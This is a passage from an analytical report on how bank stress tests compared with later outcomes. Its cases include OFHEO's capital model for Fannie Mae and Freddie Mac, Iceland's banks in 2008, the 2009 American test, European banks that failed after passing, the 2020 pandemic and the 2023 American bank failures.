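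This analysis relies partly on hindsight. Earlier research had found no strong link between local unemployment and mortgage defaults, so a modeller in 2005 could reasonably have left out unemployment, which turned out to be one of the most useful variables. Re-estimating the existing equation would not have required knowing that.

#### When a better model would have raised the alarm

The required capital depended on the difference between losses and the fees the companies earned for their guarantees, about 0.2% of the loans per year. For a hypothetical portfolio of 100, with an average of 60 outstanding over the ten years, the fees total 0.2% × 60 × 10 = 1.2. If 4% of the loans default and each loses a quarter of its value, losses are 1.0, less than the fees, so no capital is required. If 8% default, losses are 2.0 and the required capital is 0.8.

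The table shows when each version of the model would have projected net losses above 0.45% of the mortgages, the minimum for guarantees.

| Model | First net loss, OFHEO's house prices | Above 0.45%, OFHEO's house prices | Net loss in third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's house prices | Above 0.45%, actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
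| Re-estimated quarterly | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Third quarter of 2006 | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.70% | By third quarter of 2006 |

Re-estimating the model would by itself have produced the warning three quarters earlier, as would using the actual house-price path in the original model. With both changes and the added variables, the projected loss was already 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the government took over. OFHEO could certainly have re-estimated the model, but nobody in 2006 knew the path that house prices would take.

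The dates may also be too early. Frame and colleagues count a loan as a default only once foreclosure is complete, but date the default to the last payment. OFHEO assumed that 17 months passed between the two. A supervisor re-estimating the model in early 2007 would therefore not have known about many of the defaults from 2006. If the re-estimated models used those defaults, they relied on data that OFHEO would not have had.

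The calculations cover only credit losses on one type of mortgage and leave out adjustments that OFHEO made to match its model to a past regional slump, although Frame and colleagues think the omission matters little. An earlier warning might not have saved the companies, because they would have had to raise large sums quickly or cut back their lending as the housing market turned.

#### A scenario that began with rising prices

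In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11% from peak to trough. They actually fell by almost 18% on the federal housing agency's index and by roughly 30% on broader measures.

Frame and colleagues treat the mild scenario as part of the reason the companies failed despite the test, but they do not regard its mildness as proof of a bad test. A supervisor could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies would never fail, but the cost of the extra capital might exceed the benefit of greater stability.

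One criticism of OFHEO's stress test is that house prices fell too late in its scenario. They rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before starting to fall. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so many new loans would have passed through their riskiest period before prices fell. OFHEO could have noticed this without predicting the crisis, by comparing the quarters in which the scenario was severe with the ages at which loans usually default.

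The outdated coefficients probably lowered OFHEO's projected default rate at least as much as the scenario did. Replacing OFHEO's house-price path with the actual one raised the projected ten-year default rate by about 2 percentage points. Re-estimating the coefficients raised it by 1 to 3 points up to 2006 and by about 6 points at the end of 2008.

#### The missing new loans

The test covered only mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed, so the portfolio shrank as borrowers repaid their loans.

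More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run at the end of 2005 would have included none of them. These loans were also the most harmful. In the third quarter of 2008, the model with added variables projected net losses of about 5.6% on loans from each of those two years, compared with 1.4% on loans from 2004 and 0.3% on loans from 2003. Borrowers who had bought earlier had gained from years of rising prices, so prices could fall further before they owed more than their houses were worth.

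Correcting the coefficients and the scenario does not solve this problem. Even the best version of the model, run on the actual fall in house prices, showed no need for extra capital until 2006. Taken literally, this result means the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because the companies' lending standards had changed only modestly over those two years.

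The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, advised OFHEO in 2002 to keep new loans out of the test, arguing that any assumption about their amount and riskiness would be speculative. But leaving them out is an assumption too, because it treats the companies as if they take on no new loans after the day of the test. A validator could at least rerun the test with another year or two of lending on current terms and see how much the required capital changes.

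#### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to publish the test, take public comments, and describe it in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO put all the coefficients into the rule itself so that the companies could work out their capital requirements in advance. Any substantial change therefore required a new proposal, more comments, clearance by other agencies and republication.

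Frame and colleagues argue that these costs, together with the companies' political power, discouraged OFHEO from improving the model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. In 2005 an early version of that budget made the agency's funding conditional on replacing its director.

This account is plausible, but one case is not enough to separate the effect of publication from that of politics. OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so publication did not prevent every change. OFHEO might also have been able to publish a fixed procedure for re-estimating the coefficients, which would have kept the test predictable while letting the coefficients change.

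*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, adds that publishing the model let the companies take risks it measured badly, such as lending to people with poor credit histories. The evidence for this is thin, since the 2015 version reports that the 10th-percentile credit score of new borrowers fell only from 650 to 625 between 1999 and 2007.

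Publication also helped validation, because outsiders could not have rerun the original model without the published coefficients. The same trade-off applies to the Federal Reserve's (2025) plans to disclose its own models.

### System-wide tests

Before the 2008 crisis, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested whole banking systems. The IMF began around 2000, as part of its regular assessments of countries' financial sectors. A typical test estimated how a severe recession, a property crash or a sharp move in the exchange rate would affect banks' capital.

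In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) wrote that they knew of no stress test from before the crisis that had found the growing vulnerabilities. They were well placed to know because they work at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. But this was their expert judgement, and they did not compare projected capital ratios with later ones.

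*Macro stress tests and crises*, by Alfaro and Drehmann, covers 30 countries with a history of banking crises. More than a third of these countries had published stress tests from IMF assessments between 2005 and mid-2007. In the overwhelming majority of the tests, the banks appeared robust even in very severe scenarios. Not all of these countries then had a full banking crisis, so some of the reassuring results may have been right. The IMF had also pointed out possible weaknesses of the models each time.

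#### Were the scenarios severe enough?

Alfaro and Drehmann built a simple stress test for each of 43 banking crises since 1974, using only data from before that crisis, rather than back-testing the published results. Each test forecast a country's economic growth from its recent growth. They then added the worst surprise in the country's earlier data to the forecast, one year before the crisis began, and compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual one.

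For example, suppose a country's growth follows

growth = 0.6 + 0.8 × last quarter's growth + surprise.

Without surprises, growth settles at 3%. If the worst surprise on record is −2 points, growth in the stress test falls 2 points to 1% and then recovers. If growth in the crisis falls 6 points to −3%, the scenario was too mild.

| Crises | Number | Scenario milder than the crisis |
|---|---|---|
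| All | 43 | 29 |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 18 |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 11 |
| After three years of growth averaging over 2% | 29 | 24 |
| After three years of growth averaging under 2% | 14 | 5 |

Scenarios based on past data were therefore too mild in two thirds of the crises, including all of the most recent ones. The contrast between high and low growth is less informative than it looks, because a country growing by 5% has further to fall before reaching a given depth of recession than one growing by 1%. The sample also contains only crises, so it can't show how often a harsher scenario would have raised a false alarm.

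The exercise shows that supervisors who rely on history may choose mild scenarios, but it includes no banks and does not measure how well any model predicted losses under a given scenario.

#### Did the equations break down?

Alfaro and Drehmann found that the growth equation broke down around the crisis in 28 of the 43 cases. They tested whether growth over any four consecutive quarters differed from what the equation could explain, accepting a 10% chance of finding a break where there was none. They report results for the periods before, during and after the start of each crisis. If the tests for these three periods were independent, about 27% of the cases (1 − 0.9³), or 12 of the 43, would show a break by chance, well below the 28 they found.

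A run of large unexplained falls could mean that the economy had started to behave differently, in which case the stress test's equations would need to change. It could also mean that the old relationship still held but the country suffered several very bad surprises in a row. If so, a harsher scenario would be enough.

#### Crises that start in good times

Most stress tests assume that a recession comes first and causes the banks' losses, but only just over half of the 43 crises followed weak or unstable growth. In the countries where the latest crisis began in 2007, growth stayed around 2.5% until about six months into the crisis.

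Borio and colleagues attribute this to the conditions before a crisis, when credit and property prices grow quickly, few borrowers default and banks report high profits. These figures make banks look strong when they are taking the most risk. A stress test starts from the same figures, so only an extreme scenario produces serious damage, and few people will take such a scenario seriously. For example, the gap between two short-term interest rates that banks watch closely was normally 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but it rose above 3 points in the crisis. Almost everyone would have dismissed a rise that large as absurd in 2006.

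New products are especially hard to stress-test because they have no record of losses. Banks often assumed that securities backed by mortgages and other loans would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues reproduced this approach starting from February 2007, using the highest default rates ever seen on such bonds and price falls three times as large as those in the worst year since 1990. The actual losses were still larger for every rating except the highest, so a more severe scenario could hardly have made up for treating these securities like company bonds.

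### Iceland in 2008

Iceland's three main banks had assets worth nine times the country's yearly output at the end of 2007, according to the Special Investigation Commission (2010), which investigated their failure. The national supervisor, the FME, regularly tested how their capital ratios would change if share prices, bond prices and the króna moved against them while bad loans increased. A bank passed if its total capital ratio stayed at 8% or more.

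The results from FME (2006) and the ratios for June 2008, as reported by the trade magazine IPE, are below.

| Bank | 2006 test: before | After | Fall | 2008 test: before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaupthing | 12.1% | 9.2% | 2.9 | 11.2% | 10.6% | 0.6 |
| Landsbanki | 15.1% | 12.7% | 2.4 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.9 |
| Glitnir | 13.7% | 12.5% | 1.2 | 11.2% | 10.8% | 0.4 |

All three banks passed, and the FME's director called their capital ratios "solid" while urging them to maintain or even increase their capital. Nearly nine tenths of the banking system collapsed when they failed in early October, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability*.

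The projected falls should have prompted questions before then, because they had shrunk by more than half at every bank since 2006 even though markets had become far more dangerous. If the falls from the 2006 test had been applied in 2008, Landsbanki's ratio would have dropped to 7.9%, just below the pass mark, and Kaupthing's to 8.3%. There may have been a good reason for the smaller falls, such as the banks selling shares or protecting themselves against a fall in the króna, or the FME changing the size of the shocks. A validator would have needed to find out the reason before trusting the result.

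The IMF assessed Iceland at about the same time. Borio and colleagues open their paper with its statement that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", and say that the IMF released it on 19 August 2008. The document bears that date, but the IMF didn't publish it until 8 December, two months after the collapse (Central Bank of Iceland, *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland*, 2008). It can't have reassured the public before the collapse, but it shows what IMF staff believed in August.

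The same assessment contained better warnings outside the stress test. The IMF's *Iceland* (2008) notes in its summary that the banks had become more dependent on central bank loans, and that their capital "may not provide adequate buffers". The FME's test had no scenario in which lenders refused to renew their loans to the banks. Its projected ratios could have been accurate for the shocks it covered while revealing little about whether the banks would survive.

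### Stress tests as early warnings

One reply to this criticism is that nobody designed these tests to give early warning of a crisis. A conditional forecast does not claim that a recession is coming, so on this view the tests should not be blamed for failing to predict the crisis.

The reply is right about timing, but it does not excuse a test that underestimates how badly the banks would suffer once house prices fell or lenders withdrew. Borio and colleagues also dispute the history, saying that supervisors originally designed system-wide tests to find vulnerabilities in calm times. Whatever the intention, people took comfort from the results, and the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later listed stress tests among the sources of complacency before the crisis. A supervisor who wants to rely on the reply should report only that the banks would keep a certain amount of capital in a certain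 scenario, not that the system is resilient.

Borio and colleagues think stress tests work better once a crisis has started. By then the source of the trouble is usually known, banks' accounts already show some of the damage, and managers are more willing to consider bad outcomes. The results for countries with low growth fit this argument, since the simulated scenario was severe enough in nine of those 14 crises. The sample is small, though, and covers only economic growth.

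One proposal is to use early warning indicators in calm periods to decide how severe a stress test should be. When credit and property prices have both risen far above their long-term trends, supervisors would choose harsher scenarios and examine the models more closely. Such indicators have given fairly reliable signals a few years before past crises, including in data that researchers had not used to build them, though the number of crises is small.

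They also suggest making the scenario worse until the banks fail. If that takes an implausibly large shock, the model is probably missing something. If OFHEO had tried this in 2005, even with an 18% fall in house prices and a re-estimated model, it would have found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with trillions of dollars of mortgages, needed no capital against losses on their main product.

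## Stress tests since 2009 compared with what followed

The adverse scenario in the 2009 test of the largest American banks probably came closer to occurring than that of any other official stress test. The test also began after a crisis had started, which is when Borio and colleagues think such tests work best.

In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and other American supervisors began testing 19 banks with about two thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve's report, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), estimated that the banks would lose $599 billion over 2009 and 2010 in the adverse scenario. Most of the projected losses were on loans, at a two-year loss rate of 9.1%, which was higher than American commercial banks had suffered even in the 1930s. To pass, a bank had to end 2010 in this scenario with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets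 and tier 1 capital of at least 6%. Nine banks passed, and the other ten had to raise a total of $75 billion of common equity.

### A scenario that partly came true

The scenario figures below come from *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, a Yale case study by Ross, Rhee and Metrick.

| | Baseline | Adverse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unemployment, 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
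| Average unemployment, 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Output, 2009 | −2.0% | −3.3% | about −2.6% |
| Output, 2010 | +2.1% | +0.5% | about +2.7% |
| House prices in ten cities, 2009 | −14% | −22% | −2.4% |

Unemployment averaged 9.45% over the two years (BLS, *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*, 2012), close to the 9.6% in the adverse scenario. House prices did much better than even the baseline scenario.

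GAO, the congressional auditor, compared the test with the banks' 2009 results. Its *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) also charts the economy against the scenario, but the chart of economic growth is misleading because the scenario figures appear to show growth over the previous four quarters, while the actual figures show growth in a single quarter at an annual rate. This makes the 5.6% growth at the end of 2009 look much further from the scenario's −2.7% than it was.

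### Losses in the first year

The test gave only two-year totals, so GAO divided them by two. Supervisors had first given the banks a range of loss rates for each kind of loan, then made final estimates using data on each bank's loans. GAO's table of loss rates uses the original ranges divided by two. The table below also includes the final estimates divided by two, and the 2010 loss rate that would have brought the two-year total up to the final estimate.

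| Loan type | Half the original range | Half the final estimate | Actual, 2009 | Needed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Second mortgages | 6–8% | 6.9% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Company loans | 2.5–4% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 12.4% |

For credit cards, whether the test looks too mild depends on which loss estimate is used. The actual loss rate was about a tenth below half of supervisors' final two-year estimate of 22.5%. The test looks too mild against the lower original range, because actual losses were slightly above half of it.

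In dollars, card losses were 23% below half the final estimate. This gap is wider than the gap in loss rates because the amount of card lending also differed. The loss rates and dollar losses imply about $366 billion of card loans in the test and $313 billion in the comparison. Banks may have cut card lending, which the assumption of a static balance sheet rules out, or GAO may have classified some loans differently.

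Losses came closest to the estimates on loans that depend most on unemployment, which rose as much as the scenario assumed. Credit cards are an example, because borrowers tend to default when they lose their jobs. First-mortgage losses depend heavily on house prices, which barely fell, and were less than half the estimate. This pattern is consistent with loss rates that were about right for the scenario, but also with mortgage estimates that were too high.

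Mortgage losses also take longer to appear. Lenders usually write off card debt within months, while a foreclosure can take years. During 2009 the share of first mortgages seriously behind on payments rose from 7.1% to 14.9%, and the share of commercial property loans seriously behind rose from 3.3% to 8.6%. A validator who looked only at write-offs for 2009 would have missed much of this damage.

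#### How large was the gap?

Total loan losses in 2009 were $141 billion, 38% less than half of the $459 billion estimated for two years. The true gap was probably smaller.

Halving the two-year loss estimate assumes that losses are the same in each year. GAO acknowledges this weakness and says that supervisors, banks and rating agencies were all using the same method. But unemployment in the scenario was higher in the second year, so projected losses were probably higher in 2010 than in 2009. If 40% of the losses belonged in the first year, the estimate for 2009 would be $184 billion and the gap would be 23%.

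Mergers cause the other problem. If a bank buys another bank's loans, with a face value of 100, for 80, and borrowers later fail to repay 20, the buyer reports no loss because it never counted on that money. Several of the 19 banks had recently bought others, and the Federal Reserve put such discounts at $64 billion. GAO's estimates are half of the projected losses before these discounts were deducted. If the reported losses left out the discounts, as they normally would, the comparison includes these losses in the projection but not in the outcome.

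| Adjustment | Estimated loan losses for 2009 ($ billion) | Actual losses below estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half the two-year total | 229 | 38% |
| 40% of the total | 184 | 23% |
| Half, after deducting discounts | 197 | 28% |
| 40%, after deducting discounts | 158 | 11% |

The 40% share is invented, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the expected timing of losses, which nobody recorded in advance. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2010) said it was impossible to tell precisely whether the banks were doing better or worse than estimated, because the estimates did not assign losses to particular quarters. He put loan losses by the end of 2009 at about 40% of the two-year estimates. GAO's dollar figures give 31%, or 36% after deducting the discounts.

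The difference between estimate and outcome was even larger for trading. The test applied the market falls of late 2008 to the five banks with the largest trading portfolios, and half of the resulting loss was $50 billion. Markets recovered instead, and the five banks gained $57 billion. The $107 billion difference accounts for about half of the total gap between estimated and actual losses in 2009. It arose mostly because markets did not follow the scenario, so it gives little information about the trading models. The reported gains also include income from serving customers, which the test counted separately.

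#### GMAC and other exceptions

The totals hide large errors at individual banks. GMAC, the former finance arm of General Motors, lost more in the first year on each of three kinds of lending than had been estimated for the full two years. It lost $2.4 billion on first mortgages against an estimate of $2.0 billion, $1.6 billion on second mortgages against $1.1 billion, and $710 million on commercial property against $600 million.

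Some of this was a matter of timing. GMAC's managers said they had sped up the recognition of losses on existing loans at the end of 2009, partly to prepare for a share sale. But that can explain why one year's losses exceeded a two-year estimate only if some of them would otherwise have appeared after 2010. The estimate was probably too low for GMAC's mortgages, even though house prices fell far less than the scenario assumed.

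Supervisors overestimated other losses at GMAC. They had allowed for the possible bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler, but when both companies went bankrupt, the losses were smaller than expected. The Federal Reserve cut GMAC's remaining capital requirement by $1.8 billion, mainly for this reason.

Bank of New York Mellon lost $5.4 billion on securities in one year, more than the $4.2 billion estimated for two years. Such losses depend partly on managers' decisions to sell, so a validator should find out what the bank sold before attributing the error to the model.

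### The comparison nobody published

GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve compare the banks' results with the projections once the two years were over, and publish the analysis. The Federal Reserve agreed, but GAO later recorded that the Federal Reserve "did not publish a comparison". GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because by then the Federal Reserve was publishing stress-test results for each bank every year.

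Publishing new projections does not show whether the old ones were accurate. The 2009 test was a rare chance to compare a severe scenario with a real recession, and supervisors had information that outsiders lacked, including the reasons for each bank's estimates.

National figures allow a rough estimate of losses in the second year. American banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote off about 2.5% of their loans in 2009 and again in 2010, or about 5% over the two years. The test had projected 9.1% for its 19 banks. If those banks also lost as much in 2010 as in 2009, their two-year loan losses were about $282 billion, which is 62% of the projection, or 72% if the discounts on purchased loans are deducted from the projection.

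Like the test, an International Monetary Fund forecast that GAO reproduces overestimated losses, putting two-year losses at American commercial banks at 7.7% by the end of 2010. It was meant to predict what would happen, not to model a stress scenario.

A validator could still do the full comparison, since the banks' accounts for 2010 are public. Separating the effect of house prices from errors in the loss rates would be harder, because the supervisors' estimates combined models, judgement and the banks' own projections, and nobody can simply rerun that process on the actual path of the economy.

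### Loss rates or the economic scenario?

When unemployment passed the scenario's figures within months, critics said the test had been too mild. John Dugan, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, disagreed. In *The Stress Test Program One Year Later* (2010), he argued that "ultimately it is the loss rates that matter".

Dugan had a good case on severity. A given loss reduces a bank's capital by the same amount whatever unemployment rate the scenario assumes. The test also assumed that every kind of loan would do badly at once for two full years, although losses had previously peaked at different times, in 1992 for commercial property and in 2002 for credit cards.

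The loss rates described in the speech are hard to validate, though, because supervisors wanted them to be broadly consistent with the economic scenario but did not calculate them directly from it. Dugan added that a wide range of loss rates could have fitted the same scenario. If so, even if the economy had followed the scenario exactly, validators could not have told from actual losses whether 9.1% was right. Losses of 6% could have meant that the estimate was wrong, or that supervisors had deliberately added a large margin.

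There are signs that the 2009 loss estimates included a margin of caution. Some banks told GAO that the loss rates seemed to fit a worse economy than the one in the scenario. The test projected a two-year loss rate of 9.1% with unemployment at around 10%, while the highest two-year rate of the Great Depression was 8.75%, when unemployment reached about 25%. Banks in 2009 held riskier kinds of loans, such as credit cards and subprime mortgages, so the comparison does not prove that the estimate was too high. The supervisors published no central estimate beside the cautious one, so the size of any margin is unknown.

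### A test that changed its own outcome

The banks' capital ratios are even weaker evidence about the forecasts than their losses, because the test made the banks raise capital. Their combined common equity ratio rose from 5.3% to 8.3% during 2009, far above the 4% target. Common equity increased by $209 billion, but tier 1 capital, which also includes preferred shares, rose by only $10 billion, because some banks had swapped preferred shares for common ones and others had repaid preferred shares to the government. The improvement a validator found would therefore have depended on which measure they used.

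Leaving out these transactions gives a more useful comparison. In 2009 the banks' income, after additions to reserves, exceeded their losses by $108 billion. Halving the two-year projections gives a shortfall of $115 billion. The difference of $223 billion equals about 3 percentage points of risk-weighted assets, and nearly all of it comes from lower losses and trading gains. Income was within 4% of the estimate.

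Supporters also point to the recovery in confidence after the results came out in May 2009. Nine of the ten banks that needed capital raised enough privately, and share prices rose. This is evidence that the exercise was useful, but the US Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately. Hirtle and Lehnert (2014), in *Supervisory Stress Tests*, call this promise "particularly important" given the uncertainty of the time. They also cite research suggesting that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital but learned the size of the shortages from the results.

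Near-zero interest rates and other government support also helped. With the Treasury's promise in place, even inaccurate loss estimates might have calmed investors, so the recovery is weak evidence of the test's accuracy.

### European banks that failed after passing

Hirtle and Lehnert warn that the sudden collapse of a bank with a high stressed capital ratio could damage confidence in all the other results. Several European banks came close to such a collapse after the tests of 2010 and 2011. Steffen (2014), in *Robustness, Validity, and Significance of the ECB's Asset Quality Review*, reports that the 2010 test found a total capital shortage of €3.5 billion across 91 banks and that the 2011 test required eight of 90 banks to raise €2.5 billion.

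All four banks in the table passed. The 2010 ratios use tier 1 capital, and the 2011 ratios use a narrower measure, mostly common equity.

| Bank | Test | Projected ratio | Pass mark | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | July 2010 | 6.5% | 6% | Ordered to raise €13.3 billion in March 2011 |
| Bank of Ireland | July 2010 | 7.1% | 6% | Ordered to raise €5.2 billion in March 2011 |
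| Dexia (Belgium and France) | July 2011 | 10.4% | 5% | Rescued in October 2011 |
| Bankia (Spain) | July 2011 | 5.4% | 5% | Asked for €19 billion in May 2012 |

#### Ireland

Ireland asked for an international bailout four months after the 2010 test, largely because of its banks. Its central bank then ran a new test, with outside consultants examining the loans in detail. The 2010 test's main fault was probably its loss estimates, since the banks already held the property loans that ruined them. But the capital shortages found in the new test also reflect a harsher scenario and higher capital targets, so a validator should not treat the whole €13.3 billion as an error in the 2010 test.

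#### Dexia

Dexia's trouble came mostly from a risk that the EU test did not cover. The bank financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, which lenders became unwilling to renew in the autumn of 2011. The test measured capital and had no scenario in which a bank ran out of cash. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

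The test was also lenient on government bonds. It applied price falls to the bonds that banks held for trading, but banks held most of their government bonds outside their trading portfolios. In March 2012, private holders of Greek government bonds had to accept a cut of more than half in the bonds' face value. Steffen reports that critics found the scenarios too lenient and the treatment of government debt inadequate.

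#### Bankia

Bankia's starting data were wrong. The bank, formed from seven savings banks, first reported a profit of about €0.3 billion for 2011. In May 2012 new managers replaced this with a loss of about €3 billion. A stress test that starts from understated bad loans will understate later losses even if its equations are perfect. Spain's recession added to the losses, but a review of individual loans, like the one before the 2014 test, could have found part of the problem in advance.

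These individual failures cannot show how accurate the tests were for other banks, and statistical back-tests of the EU exercises found some value in their loss projections. But those back-tests measure average errors, which one failed bank barely affects. If a bank passes with a capital ratio of 10.4% and needs a rescue three months later, the test has failed seriously even if the average error is small.

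### The pandemic of 2020

In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published an adverse scenario in which unemployment would rise gradually to 10% in the second half of 2021. The pandemic pushed actual unemployment to 14.8% within two months, but loan losses hardly rose.

| | Projected in the 2020 test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment | 10% | 14.8% |
| House prices | −28% | about +10% in 2020 |
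| Loan losses over nine quarters | 6.3% | about 0.8% at all insured banks |
| Combined common equity ratio | From 12.0% to a low of 9.9% | 13.0% at the end of 2020 |

Public support explains much of the gap. Congress paid for extra unemployment benefits, cheques to households and loans to small businesses, many of which were later forgiven. Borrowers could postpone mortgage payments. After-tax household income rose in 2020 even though millions of people had lost their jobs. The Federal Reserve also limited large banks' dividends and barred them from buying back shares for part of the year, which directly supported their capital ratios.

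The scenario also contributed, because unemployment fell quickly and house prices rose. Unemployment averaged 8.1% in 2020, so a validator who used the monthly peak would exaggerate how bad the year was.

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve added three harsher scenarios, with unemployment peaking between 15.6% and 19.5%. It projected loan losses of $560 billion to $700 billion and a minimum common equity ratio of 7.7% to 9.5%. These projections left out the stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits that households received, so the low losses that followed can't show that the projections were wrong.

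The result of a validation also depended on when it was done. Insured banks set aside about $115 billion for bad loans in the first half of 2020, more than twice the amount for all of 2019. A comparison in July 2020 would have made the projections look reasonable, but in 2021 the banks reversed much of that provision because the losses had not occurred.

#### The danger of refitting a model to 2020

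A conditional back-test on 2020 can reject a good model. With unemployment at 8.1%, the two hypothetical loss equations above project loss rates of 2.2% and 3.5%, but insured banks lost about 0.5% of their loans that year. Both equations fail the test, even if one of them correctly describes losses in a recession without special support.

Adding the year to the fitting data is worse. In the earlier example, 80 calm quarters had average unemployment of 4.6% and gave a slope of 0.30. Adding four unusual quarters, with unemployment at 8.1% and a yearly loss rate of 0.5%, cuts the model's response to unemployment by more than two thirds, to a slope of about 0.09. The projected loss rate at 10% unemployment drops from 2.8% to 1.6%.

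The modeller could leave out the 2020 quarters, or include household income so that the model accounts for government support. Leaving them out assumes that the government will not give similar help in the next recession. If income is included, the scenario must specify how much help the government will give. In either case, the validator should ask for the projected capital ratio with and without the 2020 data, since a large difference would show that the result depends on an assumption about future policy.

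### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic Bank failed in May, each with assets of more than $100 billion. The first explanation for why stress testing gave no warning of these failures is that none of the three banks was in the Federal Reserve's 2022 test. A 2018 law had reduced testing for banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly, and under the rules for newly large banks its first official test would have been in 2024. The Federal Reserve applied its test to holding companies, which Signature and First Republic did not have.

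Including Silicon Valley Bank in the 2022 stress test would probably not have been enough to reveal its interest-rate risk, because the adverse scenario assumed low rates. It kept short-term interest rates near zero and cut the yield on ten-year government bonds to 0.75%, as is normal for a recession scenario. The Federal Reserve instead raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% a year later, to bring down inflation. Falling rates raise the value of existing bonds, so the scenario would have shown a gain on the assets that caused the bank's losses.

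A scenario with rising rates might still have missed the problem, because of how the capital ratio is measured. At the end of 2022 the bank's parent company reported common equity of about $13.7 billion, or 12% of its risk-weighted assets. Its bonds were worth about $17.7 billion less than they had cost. The rules let it leave these losses out of regulatory capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. If it had deducted them, with tax relief at an assumed 25%, its common equity would have been about

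13.7 − 0.75 × 17.7 = 0.4 billion dollars,

or less than 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

The losses became urgent when depositors left. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw about $100 billion more the day after. The American stress test, like the EU test that Dexia passed, did not include such a run. It usually assumes that a bank keeps its deposits, in which case higher interest rates can even raise projected income.

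A model that used the actual path of interest rates and assumed such a bank would keep its bonds and deposits might therefore have correctly projected a common equity ratio of around 12%. To find the danger, a validator would have needed to deduct the bond losses from that equity and estimate how many depositors could leave before the bank had to sell the bonds.

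## Why supervisors share no validation standard

The Basel Committee has a numerical test for value-at-risk models but none for stress tests. Its *Stress testing principles* (2018) gives supervisors and banks nine principles, two of which directly concern validation: models should be fit for purpose, and both the models and their results should be regularly challenged and reviewed. The principles set no maximum error and require no back-test. Supervisors could therefore claim to comply whether they compare every loss model with later losses or only have a colleague read the documentation.

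### What each supervisor does

| | Federal Reserve | European Union | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the projections | Federal Reserve staff, with their own models | Mostly the banks | The banks, with adjustments by Bank of England staff |
| Who checks them | A separate validation group inside the Federal Reserve | The European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors | Bank of England staff |
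| Main benchmarks | Alternative models and the banks' own projections | Supervisors' models and other banks' projections | The central bank's models and other banks' projections |
| Regular public comparison with outcomes | No | No | No |
| Public information | Results by bank, plus model equations and coefficients | Results by bank, including loss rates by country | Results by bank and an outline of the method |

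Supervisors mostly check stress-test forecasts by comparing them with other forecasts. In the EU, the EBA writes the method and publishes the results, while the ECB and national supervisors compare each bank's projections with their own models and with similar banks. A bank whose projected losses look too low must justify or change them. These comparisons can catch a bank that is more optimistic than its peers, but not an error that all the banks and the supervisors' models share. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors criticised the EBA for relying on supervisors to do these checks without overseeing how well they did them.

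Another reason the Bank of England's results are hard to back-test is that its staff adjust the banks' submissions using several models and their own judgement, so nobody can simply rerun the process on the economy that followed. The 2009 American test had the same problem. Since May 2024 the Bank's supervisory arm has expected large British banks to have their models validated independently, but that policy does not cover the Bank of England's own models.

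The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so it could do a conditional back-test more easily than the other two. Under its stated principles, these models should be independent of banks' projections, forward-looking, consistent across banks, simple where appropriate, stable, conservative and able to capture severe stress. None of these principles limits the size of the error. The Federal Reserve is also conservative when a bank's data on a portfolio are too poor to use, and may assign the portfolio a loss rate at the 90th percentile of those projected for other banks. A validator has to exclude such cases before judging the loss model, because the high rate is a penalty for bad data.

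The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal behind the reforms of 2026, defends the simple rule for loan-loss allowances partly by benchmarking it against the banks' own projections. Total provisions under the rule come out close to those the banks project under a newer accounting standard. This supports the simplification but is weak evidence that the level of losses is right, since the banks and the Federal Reserve learned what a severe recession looks like from the same crisis.

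### The American guidance in force in 2026

SR 11-7, a guidance letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the usual reference for model validation at American banks for 15 years. It divided validation into checking a model's reasoning, monitoring the model in use (including by comparing it with benchmarks), and comparing its output with actual outcomes, for instance in a back-test.

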